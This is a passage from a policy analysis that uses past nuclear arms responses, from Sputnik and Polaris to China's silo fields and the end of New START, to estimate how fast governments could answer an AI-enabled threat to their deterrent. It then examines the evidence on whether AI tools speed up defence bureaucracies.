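Comparing the schedules before and after Sputnik is the best way to estimate its effect. Neil McElroy, who replaced Wilson that October, gave Eisenhower the new target dates in the *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower* reporting on progress in December.

| Missile | Target before Sputnik | Target after Sputnik | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thor | 1959 to 1960 | December 1958 | June 1959 |
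| Atlas | July 1959 | June 1959 | October 1959 |
| Polaris | 1963 | October 1960 | November 1960 |

Sputnik did not measurably speed up the first Atlas, which arrived three months later than scheduled in the plan Wilson approved on October 5. In early 1958, William Holaday, the Pentagon's director of guided missiles, said in his *Presentation on the U.S. Ballistic Missiles Program at the 353d NSC Meeting* that Atlas development had not changed because it was already "progressing as rapidly as possible". Extra money bought more missiles, and the planned force grew from four squadrons to nine. Thor also arrived within the range of dates the Air Force had expected before Sputnik.

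Polaris gained the most. The original targets were an initial capability in 1963 and a full one by 1965, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program*. The laboratory, which designed the warhead, describes the first patrol as five years ahead of schedule, but that compares a single submarine with the target date for full capability. The first patrol was between two and three years ahead of the 1963 target.

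Sputnik was responsible for only part of that. Holaday told the council that the Pentagon had decided it could accelerate Polaris because of successful tests in 1957, so the Navy might have moved the date forward anyway. But the original schedule might also have slipped, as schedules for new weapons usually do. Sputnik probably sped up Polaris by one to three years, and nobody can narrow that range much without knowing what Eisenhower would have approved without the alarm over Sputnik.

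Minuteman has no comparable earlier target, because the Air Force began it as a full program only in early 1958. At first it was treated as less urgent than Polaris. In February 1959 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted it "as soon as possible without a crash program", and it joined the list of top research priorities only that August, 22 months after Sputnik. Eisenhower committed it to production in April 1960.

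The Navy gained time on Polaris partly by accepting a shorter missile range at first. Shipbuilders at Groton, Connecticut, had laid the keel of an attack submarine on November 1, 1957. They cut the submarine apart, inserted a 130-foot missile section, and renamed it the *George Washington*. Its missiles had a range of about 1,000 nautical miles. A document published by the National Security Archive shows that the Navy did not expect the 1,500-mile version until mid-1963. The submarine therefore had to patrol closer to the Soviet Union, where Soviet forces had a better chance of finding it.

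Twenty days after Sputnik, in the U.S. Navy's *Preliminary Views on POLARIS in Relation to Recent Events* (1957), Rear Admiral Roy Johnson estimated that a crash program might put the first Polaris submarine in the fleet by summer 1961. He thought the Navy might fill the gap by putting Polaris missiles on 15 to 20 disguised merchant ships, which could hide among ordinary traffic and might cost as little as $150 million in total. The Navy never needed the ships, because the submarine was ready more than six months earlier than he had estimated.

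When Sputnik launched, the Polaris program was already under way, and its original schedule left 63 to 75 months until the missile was ready. With top priority, ample money and a frightened public, the Navy finished in 37 months, about 1.7 to 2 times as fast as planned.

### Eisenhower's limits on spending

The Gaither panel recommended a much larger response than the United States made. It called for 600 Atlas and Titan missiles by mid-1963, instead of the 130 that existing programs would provide, as well as 18 Polaris submarines by 1965 and a nationwide system of fallout shelters. The panel estimated the cost at $44 billion over five years, which would have added nearly a quarter to a defense budget that Eisenhower had planned to hold at $38 billion a year.

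Eisenhower agreed to increases but kept the defense budget under $40 billion. His administration requested about $39.1 billion in new defense funds for fiscal year 1959, around 3 percent above the old ceiling. By contrast, Truman and Congress had more than tripled defense appropriations within a year of North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. The Treasury and two other economic agencies warned that the Gaither program would require steep tax increases or large deficits, along with controls on credit, labor and materials.

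There was also a technical argument for restraint. Quarles questioned the goal of 600 first-generation missiles because Minuteman would be easier to protect in silos and keep on alert. If the government had rushed to build Atlas in bulk, it would have owned hundreds of expensive missiles just as a better one came into service. Eisenhower still expanded the program in steps. Polaris grew from three submarines to 14 by October 1960, and the planned Atlas and Titan force from 13 squadrons to 27.

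The armed services made it hard to tell urgent requests from opportunistic ones. In early 1958, McElroy asked the Joint Chiefs how they would spend an extra $1.5 billion or $2.5 billion. Each service chief accepted almost everything his own service had requested and drastically cut the other services' requests. The amounts the chiefs wanted for their own services totaled more than $3.2 billion.

The Army wanted $682 million for Nike-Zeus, a system to shoot down missiles, and McElroy had suggested $225 million. Pentagon evaluators concluded in 1959 that a large attack could quickly overwhelm Nike-Zeus, and the administration refused to put it into production. If the president had approved every request in the months after Sputnik, he would have bought a defense that did not work.

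In January 1958, Eisenhower gave five groups of programs top priority without ranking them against each other. The list covered nearly every large missile project, so officials could not use it to decide between two projects that needed the same scarce part or engineer. A country responding to an AI buildup would probably also be tempted to give many projects equal priority, since every military service would have one that seemed to answer the threat.

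### The missile gap

Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union could build a powerful rocket but not how many it was building, so American intelligence had to guess. In March 1957 it had expected the first Soviet intercontinental missiles in 1960 or 1961. By December it was forecasting ten prototypes by mid-1959, 100 operational missiles by mid-1960 and 500 two or three years after that. On that forecast, the United States would fall far behind if it kept to its own plans, and this feared shortfall became known as the "missile gap".

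The Soviet Union in fact deployed very few. An August 1960 estimate put the number operational at the start of that year at "a few", but forecasts for mid-1963 still ranged from the Army's 200 to the Air Force's 700. American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union until May 1960, but had not covered enough of it to settle the question. By the summer of 1961, other intelligence had shown that there was no large deployment. Poole, who wrote the official history's chapter on the subject, concludes that the gap "probably never existed".

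Eisenhower and his advisers doubted that a missile gap would matter much. Soon after Sputnik, Eisenhower was confident that American bombers would outmatch Soviet missiles for the next few years. General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told him in early 1959 that the Strategic Air Command was four times the size of its Soviet counterpart and "ten times as good". But the Democrats had campaigned on closing the gap, and President Kennedy expanded the Polaris and Minuteman missile programs after taking office in 1961.

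The expansion was part of a larger American advantage that Moscow saw quite differently. In the summer of 1961, Kennedy's staff studied how the United States might exploit the small size of the Soviet force, according to an essay in Marolda, Rosenberg and colleagues' *More Bang for the Buck* (1994). In their plan, a few bombers would fly at 500 feet through gaps in Soviet air defenses at night and attack together with intercontinental and Polaris missiles. They estimated that at most two Soviet intercontinental missiles would survive.

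The United States had developed Polaris largely to retaliate after a Soviet first strike, but within a year of the first patrol officials were considering using it in an American first strike. Staff who studied such an attack thought Soviet retaliation could kill up to nine million Americans or 36 million Europeans, and more than 100 million people if Soviet forces were on alert when the attack began. There is no sign that the study became an operational plan. By September 1963, a National Security Council committee had concluded that even if the United States struck first, the Soviet Union could still do unacceptable damage.

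A response to an exaggerated threat can therefore endanger the rival that prompted it. If China overestimated an American AI program and built a large arsenal in reply, the United States might then face a real threat because of China's mistake. The choice of weapon affects how damaging such a mistake is. A submarine on patrol is hard to destroy whether the enemy has ten missiles or 500, so Polaris was useful even though the forecasts were wrong. The Thors and Jupiters were much easier to attack because they stood above ground at fixed bases within range of Soviet weapons. Poole thinks politics and psychology probably drove their deployment more than military need.

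### Sputnik as a guide to an AI buildup

The United States had evidence of the danger before Sputnik. The Soviet Union announced a successful intercontinental missile test on August 26, more than five weeks before the satellite's launch. American radars in Turkey had been tracking Soviet missile activity, and the newspaper columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop knew about it but had agreed with Wilson not to publish the story. Yet the Pentagon began to reverse its missile cuts only after Sputnik. A harmless satellite that the whole world could follow did more to change policy than direct evidence of the missile. Evidence that an AI system can track submarines would probably be much more like the radar data than the satellite.

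The United States also had suitable technology in development. By the end of 1957 the Navy had tested solid-fuel motors and a way to launch the missile with gas, and engineers had completed an early laboratory design of the guidance system. Polaris took five years from the opening of the Special Projects Office in November 1955. A defender facing a new kind of sensor might have no program to accelerate, and would have to learn how the sensor worked before designing a way to defeat it. This is less of a problem for simple protection such as decoys and road netting, which use technology older than Polaris.

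Industry had spare capacity in 1957. Contractors had just been told to cut overtime, so they could increase output by restoring it. Four shipyards built the first five missile submarines, and one of the yards already had a suitable hull under construction. The Air Force's ballistic missile program employed about 55,000 industrial and military workers by early 1958. Today only two American yards build nuclear submarines, and both have struggled to find enough skilled workers. The Navy could again turn attack submarines into missile submarines, but it is already short of them.

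The slow Soviet deployment was the United States' greatest advantage, because it meant the speed of the American response was never tested. If the Soviet Union had fielded 100 missiles by mid-1960, as American intelligence predicted, Polaris would have been four to five months late, compared with two and a half to three and a half years late on its original schedule, and would have started with only one submarine and 16 missiles. The bomber alert, which began before Sputnik, reached its goal in May 1960 and would have protected far more weapons at the most dangerous moment.

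If Sputnik had been the first visible sign of a two-year AI-driven buildup, the buildup would have finished 13 months before Polaris entered service. By then, in October 1959, the United States had its first Atlas missile, a few squadrons of Thor missiles in Britain and many more bombers ready to take off at short notice. Only the bombers had a good chance of surviving a surprise attack, and only if they had enough warning to take off.

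## Other nuclear responses since 1945

Sputnik was an unusually favorable case, because the United States had suitable missiles in development and the Soviet threat grew slowly. Other responses to a rival's advance have taken from just over three years to more than seventeen.

| Response | Trigger | Political decision | First working response | Time from trigger | Already in hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
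| Soviet atomic bomb | Hiroshima, August 6, 1945 | August 20, 1945 | Test, August 29, 1949 | 4 years | Small wartime project, stolen American designs |
| US hydrogen bomb | Soviet test, August 29, 1949 | January 31, 1950 | Test, November 1, 1952 | 3 years 2 months | Atomic bombs and laboratories, but no workable design |
| Soviet hydrogen bomb | Truman's announcement, January 31, 1950 | February 26, 1950 | Test, August 12, 1953 | 3 years 6 months | Atomic bomb, early design work |
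| British hydrogen bomb | US test, November 1952 | July 1954 | Test, November 1957 | 5 years | Atomic bomb |
| Russia's Avangard glider | US leaves the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, June 2002 | Not public | In service, December 2019 | 17 years 6 months | Soviet research, old missiles to carry it |
| China's silo fields | Disputed | Not public, but before March 2020 | About 100 silos loaded by December 2025, according to the Pentagon | Unclear | Tested missiles, stored plutonium |
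| US answer to China's silos | Silo fields become public, mid-2021 | None yet on a larger force | None yet | More than 5 years so far | Spare warheads and missile tubes |

The four bomb programs, in two democracies and a dictatorship, took 33 to 48 months from decision to test. The time spent deciding varied much more, from two weeks in Moscow in 1945 to 20 months in London.

However, a country can test a device well before it has a usable weapon. The device the United States tested in November 1952 weighed about 80 tons and needed its own refrigeration plant. The United States had no hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry until 1954.

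### The Soviet atomic bomb

Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed an edict of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) that put all atomic work under a nine-member committee led by Lavrenty Beria, his security chief. Beria's committee had its own staff, budget and bank account. No other organization could interfere with its factories or ask about their work without special permission. The committee had ten days to recommend which laboratories and plants to take over. Beria was also to organize spying on foreign atomic programs.

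The following June, *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (1946) ordered the Interior Ministry to build a weapons laboratory without waiting for an approved design or cost estimate. Workers there would earn 75 to 100 percent more than the usual salary. The laboratory had to have a plutonium bomb ready for testing by January 1, 1948.

Stalin had thus removed most of the delays that American emergency procurement powers are meant to reduce. The bomb still took 38 months from the resolution instead of the planned 18. Plutonium was a major bottleneck. The reactor that produced it started up only in June 1948, five months after the bomb was due.

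The Soviet project would have taken longer if it had begun in 1945. A decree of September 1942 officially started work on a bomb, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, although only about twenty physicists worked on it during the war, according to the Nuclear Museum. Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, traces the project's scientific basis to the 1920s and 1930s, when a Leningrad institute built Europe's first cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. Shamberg objects to accounts that credit spies rather than scientists. But the first Soviet bomb was a copy of the American plutonium bomb, so its builders knew from the start that the design worked.

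The United States also misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union was progressing. According to the foreword to Shamberg's study, American policy had assumed the Soviets were about a decade from a usable nuclear capability.

### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion, and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. After the Soviet test of 1949, Edward Teller and other American scientists wanted to build one quickly. The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists led by J. Robert Oppenheimer that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed a crash program. According to the Nuclear Museum, two of its members, Enrico Fermi and I.I. Rabi, said the bomb was a weapon that in practical effect was "almost one of genocide".

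Senator Brien McMahon pressed for the crash program, and by mid-January 1950 the *New York Times* was writing about the weapon. According to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman complained of "being blitzed into the thing by the military establishment" but seems to have had little real doubt about the outcome. He decided on January 31, the same day he ordered the review that became NSC-68. His order on the weapon was more cautious than its reputation suggests. In a letter to the commission's chairman, Truman (1950) asked for a study of whether such a weapon was technically feasible, and left the scale and pace of the work to the commission and the Pentagon.

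When Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb, nobody knew how to build one. Teller and the mathematician Stanisław Ulam devised a workable design a year later, in January 1951. A test that May confirmed the main principle, and the full device exploded 18 months later. More money and a higher priority could have sped up the engineering, but they could not guarantee that anyone would find a workable design.

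The hydrogen bomb also did not protect American bombers from a Soviet attack. Its supporters wanted to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. A later official letter published by the U.S. State Department said that about 100 deliverable hydrogen bombs would be a military potential of the greatest importance, and that it would be "disastrous" if the Soviet Union got them first. The Soviet government responded to Truman's announcement within four weeks by ordering its own hydrogen bomb. Its 1953 device used a more limited design, and Soviet scientists did not test one comparable to the American type until November 1955. Britain's motives were partly political, since Churchill's ministers wanted the country to keep its influence as a world power.

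### Russia's response to missile defense

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 strictly limited American and Soviet missile defenses. The United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001 and left the treaty on June 13, 2002. Russia feared that a large American missile defense could stop whatever Russian missiles survived a first strike.

Russia first responded one day later, declaring that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads but had never entered into force. Russia already had such missiles, and keeping them was a cheap way to overwhelm a missile defense.

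The new weapons came much later. Avangard is a glider that separates from its missile and steers toward the target, which makes it hard to predict where to intercept it. Soviet engineers had begun studying such gliders in the 1980s. President Putin spoke publicly about new maneuvering weapons in early 2004, and the first Avangards entered service almost 16 years later. Gebara (2026), an Air Force general, told a House subcommittee in April that Russia's other "novel" systems include a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered underwater drone. Both were still in testing in late 2025.

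Russia did not need to respond quickly. By the end of 2017 the United States had only 44 interceptors to defend its territory against long-range missiles, while its treaty with Russia allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. If just a tenth of that number had survived a first strike, about 155 warheads would still have faced 44 interceptors. Russia built the new weapons as insurance against a much larger shield, and perhaps to advertise its technology. Their development is therefore weak evidence of how fast Russia could have responded if the United States had built that shield in three years.

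### China's decades with a small arsenal

China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964, and more than half a century later the Pentagon still put its stockpile in the low 200s. The Defense Intelligence Agency had expected much faster growth, projecting more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994 in a 1984 study and more than 460 by 2020 in a 1999 study (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, which reports these projections, estimates the present stockpile at about 620.

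US officials overestimated the growth of China's nuclear arsenal for decades, then began to underestimate it. In 2025 the head of US Strategic Command said that China had "outpaced every previous estimate that we've made" (Schneider, 2026, *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*). That can be true only of recent estimates, because the earlier ones were too high. Officials who remembered those earlier estimates had some reason to distrust a warning of rapid growth.

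China has never explained the buildup, so nobody outside its leadership can say how long the response took. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, reports that a government white paper came close to an explanation in November 2025. It accused the United States of blurring the line between missile defense and offense, and said that China was improving its forces' ability to survive an attack and penetrate defenses. China started digging in March 2020, which was almost 18 years after the trigger if that was the end of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but only three years after it if the trigger was the 2017 arrival in South Korea of an American missile-defense battery that China strongly opposed.

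Once construction began, China quickly built 320 silos in three desert fields, mostly beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles. It could also add warheads quickly because it had stored the material for them. Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate of 2.9 tonnes of plutonium and 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for perhaps 1,000 warheads by around 2030. China had stopped making plutonium for weapons in quantity decades earlier. Going far beyond 1,000 warheads would require new production, which would probably be slower.

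In early 2024 American intelligence reported that corruption had left some of the silos with lids that would not open properly. That spring, satellites photographed covers over more than 30 silos in one field, probably for repairs. The Pentagon says China has since loaded missiles into more than 100 silos, but Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in commercial satellite images. An outsider who considered the response complete once the silos were built could therefore have dated its completion years too early.

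China also changed how its crews train. In a 2021 exercise, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. The commander skipped the usual evacuation and ordered the crews to launch from their current position. The report did not specify whether the battalion was nuclear. Kristensen and colleagues do not consider such drills proof that China has adopted launch on warning.

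### The American answer to China

The United States could enlarge its deployed strategic force without waiting for new missiles or submarines, though it has still not decided whether to.

One option is to use missile tubes that the Navy closed to comply with New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian deployed forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that each Ohio-class submarine carries 20 missiles but was designed for 24. Twelve operational submarines carry up to 240 missiles with around 1,000 warheads. Four more missiles per submarine, with the same average load, would add about 200 warheads. Congress has already paid to reopen the tubes.

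The Air Force could also put extra warheads on its 400 deployed Minuteman missiles, which now carry one each but were built to carry three. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Ready to Deploy More Nukes Once Arms Control Treaty Ends* reported that, before the treaty expired, the commander of the Air Force's nuclear forces said they were "ready and prepared to execute" such an order. But The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* notes that some missiles would need new parts, and that the cost and timing are unclear. According to the Arms Control Association, Congress has ordered the Pentagon to study and plan for adding the warheads.

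Restoring nuclear weapons to some B-52 bombers would cost $4.5 million, according to *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million* (Albon, 2024). The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes about a thousand times as much for the Sentinel missile.

The hesitation is mostly political. Supporters of a larger force want enough weapons to deter Russia and China in simultaneous or successive wars. Opponents expect both countries to respond by building more weapons. Elbridge Colby, who runs the Pentagon's nuclear review, said in August that neither the United States nor China could "absolutely dominate" because both had nuclear weapons. Washington has traditionally refused to admit that so openly. American submarines at sea can still retaliate, which makes delay less dangerous.

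Adding warheads is also a poor defense against a rival that can find submarines. A submarine with 24 missiles is no harder to sink than one with 20, and sinking it destroys more weapons. Extra warheads help most when the attacker is likely to miss some launchers.

### After New START

New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in more than half a century. Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to the main limits for another year, without verification. Trump said the offer "sounds like a good idea to me", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, but did not accept it. On the day the treaty ended, he called for a new one instead.

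Six days later, Russia's foreign minister said Moscow would respect the old limits as long as Washington did (PBS, *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*, 2026). In July, a Russian ambassador accused the United States of preparing to use its spare capacity but acknowledged that Washington had not officially announced any increase in warheads, according to the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026). In September, a Kremlin spokesman complained that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

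On November 19, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps toward limits in their joint statement, but reported that Xi left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it negotiates. The statement set no timetable for the dialogue, and Putin said it had no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

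Either the United States or Russia could now expand its nuclear forces fairly quickly. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told a Senate committee that Russia could "very rapidly" take warheads out of storage and fit them to missiles, according to Breaking Defense (2026). She wanted the United States to accept Putin's offer in order to prevent that. Satellite images show silos, but not how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. American and Russian inspectors checked those in person until the visits stopped in 2020. A rival might therefore discover a buildup only after it was complete.

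### What separated the fast cases from the slow ones

The fast responses all had a clear trigger and a leader who wanted results. According to Shamberg, Stalin felt exposed to American blackmail and even attack. Truman had just lost the American nuclear monopoly. Putin, Xi and recent American presidents already had forces that could retaliate, so they risked little by waiting. A defender whose only deterrent was about to fail would have much more reason to hurry than these leaders did.

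Existing technology mattered just as much, but it did not guarantee a fast response. The United States already had the parts for a larger force when the Chinese silo fields appeared, but five years later it has not decided whether to use them. The hydrogen bomb took less time, even though its scientists had no design when they started.

The fast programs also had an easier problem than an AI-driven buildup might create, because they had to match or overtake a rival's weapon rather than restore a force that the rival had learned to destroy. The Soviet Union had its bomb after four years but took much longer to build an arsenal that could reliably survive an American attack. The official finding that an American first strike would still bring unacceptable retaliation came only in 1963, eighteen years after Hiroshima. American leaders may have been deterred well before then, because even a few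 surviving weapons could have killed millions.

### Years without a secure deterrent

The Soviet Union therefore survived many years without a secure deterrent, including four with no atomic bomb. China did too, since it tested a bomb in 1964 but had no missile that could reach the continental United States until 1981. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before the first test, but the United States never did. In 1969, during a border conflict with China, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet attack on the sites, but the Soviet Union did not attack them either.

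Restraint probably mattered, but so did the limits of what an attacker could do. The United States had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, while the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response to an attack. China had a huge territory and army, and an attacker could not be sure of destroying every weapon. These states were vulnerable for years, but no rival had an easy and reliable way to disarm them. If AI made an attacker confident that it could do so, their survival would be much less reassuring.

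### The cases missing from the record

Lists of nuclear responses overrepresent programs that were completed, such as the Soviet bomb program. Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, before either country could use its reactor to make a bomb. Iraq and Syria had no nuclear weapons, so they are imperfect comparisons, but the strikes show that an attacker can act before a response is complete.

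No country has tried to disarm a nuclear-armed rival in a surprise attack, so the cases do not include the most relevant kind of failure. This may be because threatened governments have always responded well enough, because no attacker has had the means, or because leaders with an advantage were unwilling to use it. Seven cases are too few to show which explanation is right, particularly when the starting dates are open to argument. For example, the Soviet bomb took almost seven years instead of four if the count starts from the wartime decree of 1942.

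The threats in these cases also grew more slowly than AI-driven buildups are claimed to. China has added roughly 70 warheads a year since 2020. After leaving the missile-defense treaty, the United States took 13 years to go from its first long-range interceptors in Alaska, in 2004, to 44 in 2017. A rival that built a disarming capability in two years would have finished before any of the four bomb programs reached its first test.

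## Whether AI tools make defence ministries faster

Truman's officials took two and a half months to write NSC-68. An AI model can now draft a report of that length in minutes, and more than half of the Pentagon's workforce has used such a model. It is much less clear that this brings new missiles or decoys into service sooner. The Pentagon has made many claims about the time AI saves, but it has published few measurements, and none covers a whole weapon program.

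### Tools for paperwork

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main AI platform, opened in December 2025 and gives troops, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models, including Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*, reported in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it. James Mazol, a senior research official, estimated that about half a million of them used it nearly every day.

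Other official counts are hard to reconcile with these. In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026), three times Mazol's later figure. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports an official's count for a single week that was higher than Mazol's total for everyone who had ever used the platform. Adoption has clearly been fast, but the number of people who log in is weak evidence of how much time they save.

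Michael's best-known example is a report to Congress that would normally take 200 hours of staff time but took five with AI's help. He cited no study. The number of reports Congress requires from the Pentagon rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to Fortune (2026). If AI saved 195 hours on each of 1,400 reports, the Pentagon would save about 273,000 hours a year, roughly the work of 150 full-time employees.

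Another tool, GAMECHANGER, searches more than 50,000 defense policy documents. It could help an official find which rules apply to a new decoy and who has to approve it. In June the Pentagon moved it to GenAI.mil. The Chief Digital and AI Office's announcement, *CDAO Transitions GAMECHANGER Policy Search Capabilities to GenAI.mil* (2026), said the tool often cut research "from months down to hours" but did not explain how this was measured.

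The Army is trying AI in contracting, the step between getting money and starting work. In January 2026, three of its contracting centers began testing a tool that drafts the documents officials need before they can ask companies for bids. The tool can cut that work from weeks to hours, according to *Army AI prototypes speed up acquisition, enable faster capability delivery* (Christ, 2026). Staff still had to download the files and move them into the contracting system by hand, ExecutiveGov reported. Since April, a contracting brigade based at Fort Hood has used three AI agents to do market research and to write and review descriptions of the work it wants done, according to *418th Contracting Support Brigade using AI to streamline contract support* (Rodriguez, 2026).

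| Tool | Stage of the response | Reported use | Reported saving | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil | Paperwork at every stage | 1.7 million people | 200 hours to 5 for one report | An official's example |
| GAMECHANGER | Deciding | Not given | Months to hours | Press release |
| Army contract drafting | Start of fielding | Three contracting centers | Weeks to hours | Army article on a pilot |
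| Air Force planning tools | Carrying out orders | Experiments | 19 minutes to under 1 | Comparison with human planners |

The people who would plan a nuclear response may have gained the least so far. Evidence that a rival can track American submarines would be highly classified, and in September Mazol described extending the newest models to secret and top-secret networks as still planned. Michael said such work needs its own isolated data centers. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said of computing power, "We don't have the capacity," and the Pentagon has asked for close to $30 billion in fiscal 2027 for AI supercomputers and the infrastructure to run them.

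### Battle plans in seconds

The best measurements come from a series of Air Force experiments in 2025 called DASH. In the second, planners had to work out how to strike a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. Human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, a rate 400 times as high. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), some of the AI plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather.

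The Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, nevertheless said the software was about as accurate as the human planners. Both accounts can be right, because human plans often fail too. In the third experiment, people took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

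The 97 percent figure is for the best of the seven teams' tools, and the Air Force did not give an average. The combat was simulated, and staff had to add the effects of weather by hand. The Air Force also judged its own experiment. Even so, this is much better evidence than the claims about paperwork, because it compares AI with people doing the same kind of task.

Saving 18 minutes could matter a great deal to bomber crews with half an hour's warning of an attack, but it makes almost no difference to a response that takes seven months. AI might help more with noticing the threat. The Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources and could alert an analyst sooner to a row of new radar satellites. More than 100,000 Pentagon personnel use it, according to a headline published with Harper's article. NATO agreed to buy a version in March 2025, about six months after setting out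 what it needed. British and Canadian officers took part in the third DASH experiment, but neither country's defence ministry, nor China's, has published comparable figures for its own administration.

AI summaries could also help officials who, like Betts, have too much intelligence to read. But an official can read an accurate summary and still not believe it. "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap," one expert told Pruet and colleagues, who were asking national security leaders about AI. A minister who doubts that AI could find a submarine may need to see the technology work before a faster report makes any difference.

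### More code, few more releases

Software companies have used AI for longer than defence ministries have, and their experience shows what can happen when only part of a process speeds up. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when such tools were less common.

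| Measure of output | Increase with all the AI tools studied |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | About 17 times as many |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 180 percent |
| Projects worked on | 50 percent |
| Software releases | 30 percent |

AI wrote a great deal of code, but people still had to review it, combine it with other work and decide when to release it. Usage rose even less than releases. More new apps appeared in most of the four marketplaces the study examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of them.

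The study also estimates how well extra AI output can make up for a shortage of human effort. On the scale economists use, called the elasticity of substitution, zero means not at all. The estimate is 0.25, which is low. In a simplified case, one stage that uses AI feeds one human stage of equal weight, and the amount of human effort stays the same. If the AI stage produces k times as much as before, final output is multiplied by:

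**(½ × k⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)**

The exponents follow from the estimate of 0.25. Doubling the output of the AI stage raises final output by 21 percent. Increasing it tenfold raises final output by 26 percent, and further increases add almost nothing. A ministry that already drafts its documents twice as fast would therefore gain little from drafting them ten times as fast unless its reviewers sped up too.

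These numbers do not transfer directly to weapons. Demirer and colleagues warn that software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI and that their estimates may not hold elsewhere. They also measured how much developers produced, whereas a threatened government cares mainly about how soon a particular weapon is ready. The general pattern probably carries over, and it may be stronger in defense. A software company can release a program without building a factory or getting money from a legislature, but a missile program needs both, as well as flight tests and trained crews.

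Paperwork and production can be hard to separate. In one recent delay, the Army received its second battery of hypersonic missiles at least six months late, partly because work standards on the production line were missing, inconsistent or unclear, GAO found. An AI tool might have caught some of those problems in the written instructions, but using one to draft the original contract faster would not have helped.

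The software figures may also soon be out of date. The oldest tools in the study, which only suggested the next piece of code, raised releases by 10 percent. Adding AI agents brought the increase to about 30 percent. Later tools might do more of the reviewing, but a defence ministry would have to decide to trust them with it.

### Fewer people in acquisition offices

The Pentagon has been adopting these tools while losing the staff who would use them. Between January and June 2025, it approved more than 48,000 employees, 6.3 percent of its workforce, for a program that paid them to resign. Its budget request for fiscal 2026 included about 48,400 fewer civilian positions than the year before, according to Inside Government Contracts (2026). Many of the same jobs are probably in both figures.

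Of the 48 weapon programs GAO surveyed for its July 2026 assessment, 37 reported staff reductions and 33 had trouble hiring or keeping people. Twenty-five said a hiring freeze had made recruitment harder. One office lost 38 percent of its core staff in a year and replaced only a third of those who left, leaving it about a quarter smaller.

AI could plausibly make up for much of that office's lost working time. Suppose it had 100 people and now has 75. If documents took up 40 percent of their time and AI halved the time needed for them, the 75 could do as much work as about 94 did before. But this would only bring the office nearly back to its earlier capacity, leaving nothing to speed up the program.

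Experience is harder to replace. Seven programs told GAO that they had lost institutional knowledge, and one had lost both its most experienced people and its junior staff. Another reported that an outside hire takes eight months to a year to get a security clearance and learn enough to contribute. An AI tool that can search 50,000 policy documents still can't recover the reason engineers rejected a supplier's part ten years ago if nobody wrote it down. No published figures show whether AI has offset any of these losses. Staff in one office were working through weekends to keep their program on schedule, which suggests that AI had not offset the losses there.

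### Where AI could save years

The case for optimism is that much of a weapon program consists of writing, analysis and waiting. In its call for AI contracting tools, the Army described a drafting and review process that can take more than a year, according to ExecutiveGov. Sentinel went nearly two and a half years without development approval, and the Marines waited 21 months for their first order of mine-resistant vehicles.

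Suppose a 12-year program spends two years on documents and analysis, four years waiting for reviews and decisions, and six years on engineering, construction, testing and training. These figures are invented to illustrate what would have to change for the program to finish sooner.

| Change | Length of program | Window of vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
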